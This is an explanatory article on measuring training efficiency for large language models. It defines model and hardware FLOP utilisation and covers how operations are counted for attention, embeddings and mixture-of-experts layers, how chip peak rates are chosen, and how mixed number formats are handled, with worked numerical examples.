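# Model FLOP Utilisation and Hardware FLOP Utilisation in Large Language Model Training

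## What training utilisation measures

Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) measures how efficiently a group of chips trains a neural network. It is the share of the chips' theoretical peak arithmetic rate that goes into operations the model itself requires. Hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU) also counts operations the chips repeat to save memory. For large language models, both are usually far below 100%. *Estimation*, a methods page from the research group Epoch AI, gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs. Google researchers introduced MFU in 2022 in the paper describing PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter language model.

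A FLOP is one floating-point operation, meaning one addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOPs is the plural, and FLOP/s is a rate, the number per second. In *How to Scale Your Model*, Austin, Douglas and colleagues (2025) warn that many sources write "FLOPs" when they mean the rate. Chips often perform a multiplication and an addition as a single instruction, which counts as two FLOPs because chip makers count it that way when they state their chips' speed.

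### The arithmetic in a training step

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It has billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and most of them are stored in rectangular tables called matrices. Nearly all the arithmetic in training consists of multiplying a matrix of data about the tokens by a matrix of parameters.

Multiplying a matrix with N rows and P columns by one with P rows and M columns gives a product with N × M entries. To compute each entry, the chip multiplies a row of the first matrix by a column of the second, number by number, and adds the results. This takes P multiplications and about P additions, so the whole product takes about 2 × N × P × M FLOPs. If each row of the first matrix represents a token and the second matrix holds P × M parameters, each token takes about two FLOPs per parameter.

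Training repeats the same step many thousands of times. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of text layer by layer and predicts the next token at each position. The backward pass starts from the errors in those predictions and goes through the layers in reverse, computing each parameter's gradient, which is how much the error would change if that parameter changed slightly. An optimiser then uses the gradients to adjust the parameters. Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide to training on clusters of chips, puts recent batches at roughly 4 to 60 million tokens.

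The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the book by Austin and colleagues, derives this from the chain rule. For each matrix multiplication in the forward pass, the backward pass needs two of the same size. One gives the gradient for the parameters, and the other gives the gradient for the layer's inputs, which earlier layers need. The forward pass therefore uses two FLOPs per parameter per token, and the backward pass uses four. The total of six is a rule of thumb that leaves out the part of attention that compares tokens with one another.

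The backward pass also needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, known as activations. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so engineers often have the chips discard some and calculate them again when the backward pass reaches them. This recomputation is why MFU and HFU differ.

### Number formats and the peak rate

How fast a chip can calculate depends on how many bits each number occupies. FP32 takes four bytes per number, BF16 takes two, FP8 takes one and FP4 takes half a byte. In each format, one bit holds the sign, some bits hold an exponent, which sets the scale, and any remaining bits hold the digits.

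FP4's four bits can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives. It is usable in training because each small block of numbers shares a scale factor that stretches or shrinks this list to fit the block. NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) trained a 12-billion-parameter model this way on 10 trillion tokens. The run mixed formats, keeping 16% of the model's linear layers (which multiply by parameter matrices) in BF16, because training broke down when every linear layer used FP4.

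The peak rate is the highest FLOP/s that a chip's maker specifies for a given format, based on the chip's design. In *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026) calculate it for NVIDIA's H100, a widely used graphics processing unit (GPU). The chip has 132 processing blocks. Each can perform 4,096 FLOPs per clock cycle on 16-bit numbers, and the clock for this work runs at up to 1.83 billion cycles per second. Multiplying these figures gives 989 trillion FLOP/s, or 989 TFLOP/s. In FP8 the peak doubles to 1,978 TFLOP/s. Tensor Cores, circuits that only multiply matrices, provide nearly all of this capacity. The general-purpose circuits, which handle everything else, perform a sixteenth as many operations per cycle.

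Benchmarks can come close to a chip's theoretical peak. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025) measured 1,926 TFLOP/s in BF16, 3,851 in FP8 and 7,700 in FP4 on the newer B200 chip, and put each at about 96% of the theoretical maximum.

Those tests timed isolated matrix multiplications of a convenient shape. A training run also has to move data through memory, do other kinds of arithmetic and synchronise many chips, which lowers its utilisation.

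### Splitting a model over many chips

A large model does not fit on one chip. By Hugging Face's arithmetic, a model with 7 billion parameters needs 112 gigabytes for its parameters, gradients and optimiser data before it stores a single activation, and an H100 has 80. Engineers have a few standard ways to divide the work:

- Data parallelism gives each chip, or group of chips, a full copy of the model and a different share of the batch, and the copies then average their gradients.
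- Tensor parallelism cuts up the matrices inside each layer, so that several chips each do part of the same multiplication.
- Pipeline parallelism places successive layers on different chips, which pass their results along like stations on an assembly line.

*Distributed Hybrid Parallelism for Large Language Models* (Amer, Karim and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes how large training runs combine methods of splitting work across chips. Each method requires chips to exchange data, and in a pipeline some chips stand idle until work reaches them. Waiting chips lower utilisation because they do no arithmetic, but their peak rates still count in the total against which utilisation is measured.

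### Two statements of MFU, and HFU beside them

Google's *Benchmarking FLOPs utilization on TPU v4*, a note on the company's own AI chips, defines MFU as the number of tokens a system processes per second, divided by the number it would process if every chip ran at its peak rate and did only the computation the model requires. Most later work expresses the same quantity as a ratio of FLOP/s.

Let T be the observed tokens per second, F the model FLOPs per token (those of one forward and one backward pass), n the number of chips and P the peak rate of each. Together the chips can perform n × P FLOPs per second. Each token needs F of them, so the most tokens they could process in a second is n × P / F. Dividing the observed throughput by this maximum gives

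MFU = T ÷ (n × P / F) = (T × F) / (n × P).

The numerator of the last fraction is the rate at which the chips perform model FLOPs, and the denominator is their combined peak rate. *Performance metrics*, from the documentation for Google's MaxText training software, gives a third version, which is the shortest possible time for a training step divided by the actual time.

For HFU, only the count of operations changes. Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, define hardware FLOPs as the operations the chips actually perform, repeated ones included. If recomputation adds R FLOPs per token, then

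HFU = T × (F + R) / (n × P).

A hypothetical model has 10 billion parameters, so by the rule of six it needs 60 billion FLOPs per token. It trains on 60 chips, each with a peak of 1,000 TFLOP/s, for a total of 60,000 TFLOP/s. At that rate the chips could process one million tokens per second. They actually process 450,000, so MFU is 45%. The result is the same in FLOP/s, since 450,000 tokens per second at 60 billion FLOPs each is 27,000 TFLOP/s, or 45% of 60,000.

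Now suppose this run saves memory by repeating the whole forward pass during the backward pass, which adds 20 billion FLOPs per token. The chips actually perform 36,000 TFLOP/s, so HFU is 60%. Later the engineers find enough memory to store every activation and switch recomputation off, and throughput rises to 540,000 tokens per second.

| | With recomputation | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 450,000 | 540,000 |
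| Model FLOPs per token | 60 billion | 60 billion |
| Hardware FLOPs per token | 80 billion | 60 billion |
| MFU | 45% | 54% |
| HFU | 60% | 54% |

Training now runs 20% faster. MFU has risen by the same proportion, from 45% to 54%, while HFU has fallen.

### Why Google proposed a new measure

Before 2022, most reports of training efficiency gave hardware utilisation. This can mislead, because a team that switches recomputation on can report a higher HFU for a slower run, as the table shows when read from right to left. NVIDIA (2026), in a guide to measuring both figures, also notes that HFU can rise without any gain in training speed. According to Google's note, MFU translates directly into speed because it excludes recomputation. To compare older results with its own, Google multiplied one group of published figures by 0.75, because they had included recomputation. The factor matches the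 example, where 45% is three quarters of 60%.

Hugging Face argues that a good measure should give a higher score to a chip with enough memory to skip recomputation, because it performs fewer operations and may finish sooner. MaxText's engineers also object that hardware counts depend on how someone wrote the program. Their compiler's totals can include auxiliary operations, such as reshuffling data, that are not part of the model.

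HFU, unlike MFU, measures how close the chips come to their arithmetic limit on whatever work they run. NVIDIA notes that it applies to any workload, not only to training. Both measures usually count only matrix multiplications. NVIDIA cites a 2021 study of BERT, an earlier language model, in which these made up 99.8% of the FLOPs but only 61% of the running time. The other 39% of the time adds nothing to either figure, so an engineer cannot tell from the percentage alone whether a low result comes from these other operations, communication or idle time.

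### The "GPU utilisation" on a monitoring screen

Standard monitoring tools display a percentage called GPU utilisation, which is easily confused with MFU. NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2025), the manual for the software behind these tools, defines it as the percentage of time in the last sampling period, at most one second, when at least one kernel (a program that runs on the GPU) was running. One small kernel that runs continuously therefore counts as full utilisation, even if it leaves most of the chip unused.

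Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation*, compared MFU and GPU utilisation in almost 3,000 short training runs on six types of GPU. Each run used one chip and a batch of between 1 and 128 text sequences. MFU was around 1% with a single sequence and reached 28–44% with 128, depending on the chip. On the NVIDIA chips, GPU utilisation was already 40–55% with one sequence and levelled off near 90%. On AMD's MI210, it was 100% at every batch size because the counter behind it registers only whether the chip is active.

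These were small models on single chips, with some common optimisations switched off, so the MFU values are no guide to large runs. But the gap at small batches has a general cause, which is that a chip with little data to process spends most of its time fetching parameters from memory. Austin and colleagues warn that this can limit it to a tenth of its rated speed. The chip is still busy throughout, and Enskat and Wiesner found that power draw with one sequence was about 60% of its level with 128. GPU utilisation is therefore close to useless as a measure of training efficiency, although it does reveal idle machines, and on NVIDIA's A100 it predicted power draw better than MFU did.

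### Who uses the figure

Engineers use MFU to judge how much faster a training run could go. An MFU of 25% means that the same chips could in principle train the model four times as fast, although MaxText's documentation notes that 100% is not achievable in practice. Tokens per second works just as well for comparing runs of one model on the same chips. MFU is more useful when the model or hardware changes, because a small model can process more tokens per second than a large one even if it uses the chips less efficiently. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) still gives MFU as a main measure of training performance and excludes recomputation from the FLOP count. Pedersen and colleagues at NVIDIA estimate that each percentage point of utilisation recovered across a large fleet is worth millions of dollars.

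MFU also affects how long training takes. In the invented example, training on a trillion tokens takes about 26 days at 45% MFU and about 21 days at 54%. When a developer does not disclose how much computation went into a model, outside analysts estimate it by multiplying the number of chips, the training time and the peak rate per chip by an assumed utilisation. Epoch AI prefers to calculate the number of operations from the model's size and the amount of training data where those are public, because this avoids having to assume a utilisation.

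## Counting the operations a model needs

Computing MFU requires F, the number of model FLOPs per token. Engineers calculate F from the model's design, rather than measuring it, by adding up the FLOPs in the matrix multiplications. Teams disagree about what to include, and current rules can give totals for the same model that differ by more than a quarter.

### One layer at a time

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of h numbers, where h is the model's width, and then passes the lists through L layers. Each layer has an attention part, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately.

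Korthikanti and colleagues count the operations for a batch of B sequences of s tokens each. They count 2mkn FLOPs for multiplying an m × k matrix by a k × n matrix. Attention first multiplies each token's list of h numbers by three h × h matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another's key determines how much of the second token's value goes into the first token's result. Attention then multiplies each result by a fourth h × h matrix. The feed-forward part expands each token's list to 4h numbers and reduces it back to h.

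| Operation | Matrices multiplied | FLOPs in the forward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Computing queries, keys and values | Bs × h by h × h, three times | 6Bsh² |
| Comparing queries with keys | s × h by h × s, for each sequence | 2Bs²h |
| Adding up the values | s × s by s × h, for each sequence | 2Bs²h |
| Mixing the results | Bs × h by h × h | 2Bsh² |
| Widening | Bs × h by h × 4h | 8Bsh² |
| Narrowing | Bs × 4h by 4h × h | 8Bsh² |
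| One layer | | 24Bsh² + 4Bs²h |

The s² terms arise because attention compares every token with every other in a sequence of length s. In practice, models split attention into several heads, each working on part of the h numbers, but this does not change the count because the parts add up to h.

After the last layer, the output layer multiplies each token's list by an h × v matrix to score all v tokens in the vocabulary, which takes 2Bshv FLOPs. With the backward pass included, the total for a training step is three times the forward count:

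model FLOPs per step = 3 × [L(24Bsh² + 4Bs²h) + 2Bshv] = 72BLsh²(1 + s/6h + v/12hL).

Inside the brackets, the 1 stands for the matrices in the layers, s/6h for the comparisons between tokens, and v/12hL for the output layer. GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, has 96 layers and a width of 12,288. With 2,048-token sequences and a vocabulary of 51,200, the settings in the NVIDIA team's tests, s/6h is 0.028 and v/12hL is 0.004. The total is roughly 1.08 trillion FLOPs per token, and the layers' matrices account for about 97% of it.

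### Why six FLOPs per parameter, and when the rule fails

Four h × h matrices and two h × 4h matrices hold 12h² parameters, so the 72Lh² FLOPs that each token needs in the layers are six times the layers' 12Lh² parameters. The output layer has hv parameters and takes 6hv FLOPs per token, which is the same ratio. If N is the number of parameters in all these matrices, dividing the full formula by the Bs tokens in the batch gives

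F = 6N + 12Lhs.

The first term is the rule of six, and the second is the cost of comparing tokens, which the rule leaves out.

The attention term matters more as sequences get longer relative to the width of the model. Many current models use a feed-forward part with three matrices instead of two. For these, *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* gives the ratio of the attention term to everything else in the layers as s/8h, where s is the sequence length and h is the model's width. The two are equal at a sequence length of 8h, which is about 65,000 tokens for a width of 8,192 and about 37,000 for Google's Gemma 27B, which has a width of 4,608.

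Small models are narrower, so the rule of six fails at shorter sequence lengths for them. He, Chen and colleagues (2026) counted every operator in several models at 4,096 tokens for *ForgeTrain*, a paper on training software written by AI agents. Comparing tokens took 6.4% of the FLOPs in a model with 8 billion parameters, 18.8% in one with half a billion and 26.5% in one with 130 million. MaxText's documentation puts the share at about 10% for typical models at 8,000 tokens and says it may be around 90% at 128,000. The second estimate is a little high, since the s/8h ratio implies a share of 80% at that length for a model of width 4,096.

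He and colleagues also object that the rule of six miscounts models with grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values. Sharing makes the matrices that produce keys and values smaller. The objection applies to formulas written in terms of h, such as 24Bsh², but not to six times the actual number of parameters, which already reflects the smaller matrices. The attention term stays the same because every query head still compares its queries with all the keys. According to *MFU*, a documentation page for the Kempner Institute's training software KempnerForge, grouping reduces memory traffic in this term but not arithmetic.

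### A worked example

Hu (2026), in *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model from the Llama 3 family on 8,192-token sequences. The model has 32 layers, each with 32 query heads that are 128 numbers wide. Hu used the counting rule from TorchTitan, a training program built on PyTorch:

F = 6 × (8,030,261,248 − 525,336,576) + 12 × 32 × 32 × 128 × 8,192 = 57,914,449,920.

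The first term is 45.0 billion FLOPs and the second, for attention, is 12.9 billion, or 22% of the total. The number subtracted inside the brackets is the size of the input embedding, the table that maps each of the 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary to 4,096 numbers.

The run processed 18,812 tokens per second on each GPU in 16-bit arithmetic. Hu used 2,500 TFLOP/s as the peak rate, which gives an MFU of 43.6%. The next table shows the MFU under other rules.

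| What the count includes | FLOPs per token | MFU |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters without the input embedding | 45.0 billion | 33.9% |
| All parameters | 48.2 billion | 36.3% |
| Parameters without the input embedding, plus half of attention | 51.5 billion | 38.7% |
| Parameters without the input embedding, plus all of attention (Hu's rule) | 57.9 billion | 43.6% |
| All parameters, plus all of attention | 61.1 billion | 46.0% |

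The speed of training is identical in every row.

### Embeddings and the output layer

The input embedding should not count, because the model only looks up a token's row in it and does no multiplication. KempnerForge leaves it out for this reason but counts the output layer, which is a matrix multiplication. The *Beam Model Technical Report* follows the same rule. Including the input embedding in Hu's example would raise the count by 5%.

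Some models use one table for both the input embedding and the output layer, as Korthikanti and colleagues assume in their derivation. The shared parameters then belong in the count because the output layer multiplies by them. Subtracting them as "embedding parameters" would leave out the output layer altogether. In the half-billion-parameter model that He and colleagues examined, which shares its table, the output layer accounts for 14.1% of the FLOPs, compared with only 3.6% in their 8-billion-parameter model.

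This count is easy to get wrong. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives six FLOPs per parameter for the output layer, but its closing summary lists twelve. Twelve would be right only if the input lookup were a multiplication of the same size.

### Whether to halve attention

A language model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, so it uses causal attention, in which each token can take in information only from itself and earlier tokens. In a sequence of s tokens, causal attention uses s(s + 1)/2 of the s² pairs of tokens, or about half. The derivation above counts all s² pairs.

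*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a paper from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, reports both versions for the training of its V3 model on 2,048 GPUs. Counting all pairs gives 432 TFLOP/s per GPU and an MFU of 43.73%, while counting half of them gives 385 TFLOP/s and 38.94%. The paper links the full count to Megatron, NVIDIA's training software, and the half count to FlashAttention, a widely used program for computing attention. The difference of 47 TFLOP/s is half of the attention term, so the whole term is about 22% of the larger figure, almost exactly the share in Hu's example.

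The half count fits the definition of MFU better. The model does not require the masked pairs, and good software skips most of them. *Vision-LSTM* (2024), a paper on an image model, justifies halving by noting that FlashAttention-2 runs about 1.7 times as fast with causal attention as without it. The full count matches older published figures, but it includes operations the chips never performed.

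This overstatement grows with sequence length. At 131,072 tokens, Hu's model would need 251 billion FLOPs per token by the full count and 148 billion by the half count. An MFU of 40% by the full count would be 24% by the half count.

Even figures from the same program may not be comparable over time. MaxText used to count all token pairs in causal attention and now counts half of them. Its documentation advises checking how each codebase treats causal attention before comparing results.

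Benchmarks of attention software follow another rule. *FlashAttention-3* (2024) counts 4 × sequence length² × head width × number of heads for the forward pass and halves this for causal attention. It multiplies the forward count by 2.5 to get the backward count, because the program recomputes one of its intermediate results during the backward pass. A count of model FLOPs would leave out this recomputation and multiply by 2. The paper's FLOP/s figures are therefore closer in kind to HFU than to MFU.

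### Several documents in one sequence

Training sequences often contain several documents packed end to end. Some teams let tokens attend only to tokens in their own document, which removes more pairs. If each 8,192-token sequence in Hu's example held eight documents of 1,024 tokens, the number of pairs would fall to an eighth. Attention would then take 1.6 billion FLOPs per token instead of 12.9 billion, and 3.5% of the total instead of 22%. A team that masked documents this way but kept the standard formula would overstate its MFU by 24%.

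Reflection, the company behind Beam, uses document masking and leaves the attention term out of its count. This omitted about 2% of the model FLOPs in the main stage of training, so the reported MFU is slightly too low. That estimate does not cover the stages with contexts of 32,000 and 512,000 tokens, where the omission could be much larger if the documents were long.

### Mixture-of-experts models

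A mixture-of-experts layer has many alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. The operation count should be based only on the parameters that a token uses. KempnerForge adds up the attention matrices, the experts the router picks and any shared experts that process every token. It counts layers with an ordinary feed-forward part as dense.

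KempnerForge leaves the router out of its count, which makes little difference. One of the models in *ForgeTrain* has 160 experts per layer and uses 16 of them for each token, plus a shared one. Its router has 0.6% as many parameters as those 17 experts.

Counting all parameters instead of the active ones is a far bigger mistake. According to DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion for each token, a ratio of 18 to 1. Beam has 501.3 billion and uses 23.4 billion, a ratio of 21 to 1.

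DeepSeek's published throughput provides a check on the rule. V3 trained on 272.8 billion tokens a day, or about 1,540 tokens per second on each of the 2,048 GPUs. At six FLOPs for each of 37 billion active parameters, this is 342 TFLOP/s. Subtracting this from the published throughput leaves 43 TFLOP/s for attention under the half count and 90 under the full count, close to the expected ratio of two. Counting all 671 billion parameters would give about 6,200 TFLOP/s, more than six times the chip's peak.

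An error that large is obvious, but in a model with a lower ratio of total to active parameters, the wrong figure could look plausible. KempnerForge's documentation suggests checking for double-counted FLOPs whenever MFU on H100s is above 55%, and lists a wrong expert count as one possible cause.

### Extra prediction heads and frozen components

Some models have an additional head that learns to predict a token further ahead. This head can require more compute than its size suggests. He et al. calculated that a one-layer head took 18.3% of the training FLOPs in a model with 24 ordinary layers and about a billion parameters. A second output layer accounted for 1.2 of the head's 1.45 billion FLOPs per token. Leaving the head out of the count would lower an MFU of 40% to about 33%.

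Training can also involve networks whose parameters are fixed. *Innata-0* (2026) describes training a text-to-video model in which a separate network of this kind first compressed the video at each step. Its parameters needed no gradients, so it ran only a forward pass. MFU was 25.28% for the transformer alone and 31.04% with the compression included.

Both versions are estimates based on a sample of the work on a single GPU, and both leave out padding, the filler that brings short sequences up to a common length. The lower figure is better for comparing runs, because a team that compressed its videos in advance would not do the extra work during training.

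### Layers that replace full attention

The term 12Lhs applies only if every layer compares every token with every other, and a growing number of models don't do this. *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) counts FLOPs for running models rather than training them, but the same counting problem arises in both. Two of its models use full attention in some layers and Gated DeltaNet, which keeps a fixed-size running summary instead of comparing each token with every earlier one, in the rest. One has 8 full-attention layers and 24 Gated DeltaNet layers, and the other has 15 and 45. Applying the attention term to all the layers of either model would overstate it fourfold, and the Gated DeltaNet layers need their own formula.

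Other designs keep attention but limit it to fewer tokens. With a sliding window, each token attends to a fixed number of earlier tokens, so the number of attention operations grows in proportion to the sequence length rather than its square. MaxText's engineers have adjusted their count for this. GLM-5, another model in the paper on agents, uses a small component called an indexer to score every earlier token, then applies full attention to only the 2,048 with the highest scores. The indexer's operations still grow with the square of the sequence length, so a correct count needs separate terms for scoring and attention.

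Counts from automatic tools can need manual adjustment. *Vision-LSTM* used the fvcore library, which does not count operations inside custom GPU programs. To count a rival model that relied on such programs, the researchers had to replace each one with an equivalent in ordinary PyTorch. They also halved part of the count for their own recurrent layer because an optimised version could skip the omitted operations, which gives a reasonable estimate of what the model requires rather than a count of what their code performed.

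### Rules in current use

| Source | Parameters or operations counted | Attention term |
|---|---|---|
| Korthikanti and colleagues | All matrices, with one table for input and output | All pairs |
| Hu, following TorchTitan | All parameters except the input embedding | All pairs |
| KempnerForge | Active parameters except the input embedding | All pairs |
| MaxText | Every matrix multiplication, one by one | Half, adjusted for sliding windows |
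| He and colleagues | Every operator, one by one | Half |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | Active parameters except the input embedding | None |

Rules that look alike in the table can still give different results. KempnerForge multiplies the attention term by the model's width, while Hu multiplies it by the number of heads times the width of each head. Both come to 4,096 for Hu's model. But Alibaba's Qwen3 0.6B has a width of 1,024 and 16 heads that are each 128 wide, which makes 2,048. KempnerForge's formula would give only half the attention term for this model, even though it is meant to count all pairs.

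A single benchmark can also mix rules. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (Ding, Oh and colleagues, 2026) calculates MFU from recordings of training runs on both GPUs and Google's TPUs. For GPUs, it uses the same formula as Hu, with active parameters, and divides by the full duration of a step. For TPUs, it adds up the FLOPs that Google's compiler recorded and divides by only the time the chip spent on those operations. The TPU method tends to give higher figures because it leaves out idle time, so the benchmark's GPU and TPU results are not directly comparable. If a contributor does not supply the number of active parameters for a GPU run, the software uses the total, which would make the parameter term 18 times too large for a model like V3.

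He and colleagues report higher MFU than MindSpeed, an established training program for Huawei's Ascend chips, but could not confirm that FLOPs are counted the same way in MindSpeed's logs.

Throughput in tokens per second does not depend on any of these choices. When a report gives that figure along with the model's dimensions, readers can calculate F themselves, using the same rule for every run they compare.

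## Choosing the peak rate and the time window

Two teams that count model FLOPs the same way can still report different MFU for the same run if they divide by different peak rates or average over different periods. Either choice can halve or double the result.

### Deriving a chip's peak rate

The H100's peak rate of 989 TFLOP/s requires all 132 of its processing blocks to work at full rate with the clock at 1,830 MHz. *peak FLOPS*, an online reference page, reaches the same figure by counting Tensor Cores. Each block has four, for a total of 528, and each Tensor Core performs 512 multiply-and-adds per cycle, or 1,024 FLOPs.

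It is easy to calculate the peak rate from the wrong clock speed. Most of the H100 can run at 1,980 MHz, but Pedersen and colleagues point out that its Tensor Cores reach only 1,830 MHz in the formats used for training. Using the higher clock would give a peak of 1,071 TFLOP/s and make every MFU about 8% too low. NVIDIA has not published a separate Tensor Core clock for the newer GB200, so Pedersen and colleagues used the general clock of 2,062 MHz. This gives a peak of 2,500 TFLOP/s, which matches NVIDIA's specification.

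Chips with the same name can also have different peaks. The H100 NVL has 132 processing blocks, like the standard H100, but *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) lists its peak as 835 TFLOP/s. A run at 400 TFLOP/s per GPU would have 40% utilisation on the standard H100 and 48% on the NVL.

At least three BF16 peaks are in use for NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. Hu divides by 2,500 TFLOP/s for the GB200. *ThunderSync* (Kang, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a reinforcement learning paper, divides by 2,250 for the B200. The B200 benchmark described earlier reported a measured 1,926 TFLOP/s as 96% of the maximum, which implies a peak of about 2,000. With these peaks, a run at 900 TFLOP/s per GPU would have a utilisation of 36%, 40% or 45% respectively.

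### The doubled figure on data sheets

NVIDIA's data sheets often give a rate twice as high as the one that applies to training. The higher rate assumes structured sparsity, a pattern in which two of every four numbers in a matrix are zero. The GPU skips the zeros and finishes in half the time. The data sheet still counts the skipped operations, although the GPU "doesn't actually do twice as much math" (*peak FLOPS*).

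Language models normally train on dense matrices, which don't have this pattern, so the sparse rate is the wrong denominator. Hu corrects for this by halving the sparse rate. NVIDIA specifies 360,000 TFLOP/s of sparse 16-bit arithmetic for a rack of 72 GB200 GPUs, or 5,000 TFLOP/s per GPU, so the dense rate is 2,500 TFLOP/s per GPU. Using the sparse rate would have given Hu's 16-bit run an MFU of 21.8% instead of 43.6%.

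On the H100, the sparse BF16 rate and the dense FP8 rate are both about 1,979 TFLOP/s. A reader who finds that number in a report cannot tell from the number alone whether it is the sparse BF16 rate, used by mistake, or the correct dense rate for FP8.

### How the number format changes the result

Halving the number of bits roughly doubles the peak rate, so the same throughput gives a lower MFU in a smaller format. The table shows this for a run at 400 TFLOP/s per H100.

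| Peak used | TFLOP/s | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| TF32, dense | 495 | 81% |
| BF16, dense | 989 | 40% |
| BF16, sparse | 1,979 | 20% |
| FP8, dense | 1,979 | 20% |
| FP8, sparse | 3,958 | 10% |

TF32 is a format that stores numbers in 32 bits but multiplies them with less precision.

When a report gives both MFU and FLOP/s per chip, dividing the FLOP/s by the MFU gives the peak rate it used. DeepSeek's figures for V3, 432 TFLOP/s and 43.73%, imply a peak of 988 TFLOP/s. This is the BF16 rate, although much of V3's training arithmetic was in FP8. Against the FP8 peak, the same throughput would give an MFU of about 22%.

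### An effective peak for mixed formats

Most low-precision runs keep some operations in a larger format, so no single peak fits the whole run. Pedersen and colleagues combine the peaks into one. If a run performs F₁ FLOPs in a format with peak P₁, F₂ in a format with peak P₂, and so on, the effective peak is

P = (F₁ + F₂ + …) ÷ (F₁/P₁ + F₂/P₂ + …).

Each term in the second bracket is the shortest time in which the chip could do that part of the work. The formula therefore divides the total FLOPs by the shortest possible total time, as a peak rate should. The result is a harmonic mean weighted by FLOPs. An ordinary weighted average would be too high, because the chip spends more time on each FLOP in the slower formats.

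Hu's fastest FP4 run shows how much this matters. The run used FP4 for the linear layers inside the model and BF16 for attention and the output layer. By Hu's counting rule, that makes 41.9 billion FLOPs per token in FP4 and 16.0 billion in BF16. The GB200's peak is 2,500 TFLOP/s in BF16 and four times that in FP4, so the effective peak is

57.9 ÷ (16.0/2,500 + 41.9/10,000) = about 5,460 TFLOP/s.

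BF16 accounts for 28% of the FLOPs but would take 60% of the time at peak speed. An ordinary weighted average would have given about 7,900 TFLOP/s.

The run processed 37,877 tokens per second on each GPU, or 2,194 TFLOP/s. The next table compares it with Hu's BF16 run of the same model, which processed 18,812 tokens per second.

| Peak used | BF16 run | FP4 run |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 peak | 43.6% | 87.7% |
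| Effective peak for the run's own formats | 43.6% | 40.2% |
| FP4 peak | 10.9% | 21.9% |

Hu reports the figures in the first row as "BF16 MFU". For an FP4 run, this measures training speed relative to the BF16 peak, not how fully the run used the FP4 circuits, so it can exceed 100%. With this mix of formats, the ceiling would be 218%. The advantage of this measure is that it rises in proportion to speed, so the first row correctly shows that the FP4 run was twice as fast. The second row shows that the FP4 run used a slightly smaller share of the chip's peak rate for its mix of formats.

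Besides using a different number format, the FP4 run processed more sequences at a time on each GPU and recomputed fewer layers than the BF16 run. MFU also does not measure how much a model learns from each token. This FP4 recipe ended with a training loss 6.5% above that of the BF16 run, and a slightly slower variant, at 86.3% BF16 MFU, ended 2.1% above it.

Pedersen and colleagues saw the opposite effect in a run on 6,144 GB200 GPUs. The run normally mixed FP4, FP8 and BF16, but engineers switched it to BF16 alone several times for debugging. Throughput stayed roughly constant, but the effective peak fell, so MFU rose. A reader who saw only the MFU curve might conclude that training had become faster. Counters on the chips showed the same rise because, at constant throughput, the Tensor Cores are busy for more of the time in a slower format.

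The constant throughput also suggests that the smaller formats were adding little speed at that point. One possible reason, given by Hu, is that the chip has to calculate scale factors, pack the numbers and arrange them in memory before each FP4 multiplication, and this work can use up the time saved. Even in isolated matrix multiplications on a GB200, Pedersen and colleagues measured speedups over TF32 of 1.78 times for BF16, 3.27 for FP8 and 6.10 for FP4, below the 2, 4 and 8 implied by the specified peaks.

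### The specified peak and the achievable one

No real program reaches the specified peak, so some engineers also compare their runs with the fastest matrix multiplication they can measure. *Democratizing AI* (2025), a paper on training models on supercomputers, timed multiplications of 32,768 × 32,768 matrices on two kinds of chip and took a third figure from an NVIDIA guide. The table also includes a published measurement for the H100.

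| Chip | Specified BF16 peak (TFLOP/s) | Best measured (TFLOP/s) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 | 312 | 280 | 90% |
| NVIDIA H100 | 989 | 794.5 | 80% |
| NVIDIA GH200 | 989 | 813 | 82% |
| AMD MI250X (one of its two halves) | 191.5 | 125 | 65% |

The choice of peak rate makes a large difference to the reported utilisation. A 2025 run that trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 128 H100s averaged 558 TFLOP/s per GPU, which is 56% of the specified peak and 70% of the measured maximum. Both percentages are HFU, because the operation count included recomputation and came to 8.32 FLOPs per parameter per token. Counting six FLOPs per parameter per token instead would give an MFU of about 41% against the specified peak.

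One reason for the gap between the two peaks is clock throttling. The specified peak applies only at the chip's highest clock speed, but a chip slows its clock when it draws too much power or gets too hot. Heavy matrix multiplication, the work that the peak describes, draws the most power. Pedersen and colleagues sampled an H100's clock a thousand times a second while it multiplied large BF16 matrices. The clock ranged from 1,201 to 1,558 MHz and averaged 1,352 MHz, or 74% of the Tensor Cores' maximum. At that average, the chip could not have exceeded 731 TFLOP/s even if every Tensor Core had worked in every cycle.

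This limit is below the 794.5 TFLOP/s in the table, which would need an average clock of at least 1,469 MHz. The chip used for that measurement must have throttled less. Achievable peaks therefore depend on test conditions, including cooling, power limits, software and matrix shapes.

For its own chips, AMD publishes max-achievable FLOPs, the best sustained rate across a range of matrix sizes. *Posts by Ben Sander* (Sander, 2025) describes measuring this rate on the MI300X and MI325X by searching for the best matrix sizes, and gives the median clock frequency with the results. In October 2026, *Posts by Evan Masters* (Masters, 2026) introduced a third measure, Typical Attained FLOPs, which weights sustained rates by the number of FLOPs.

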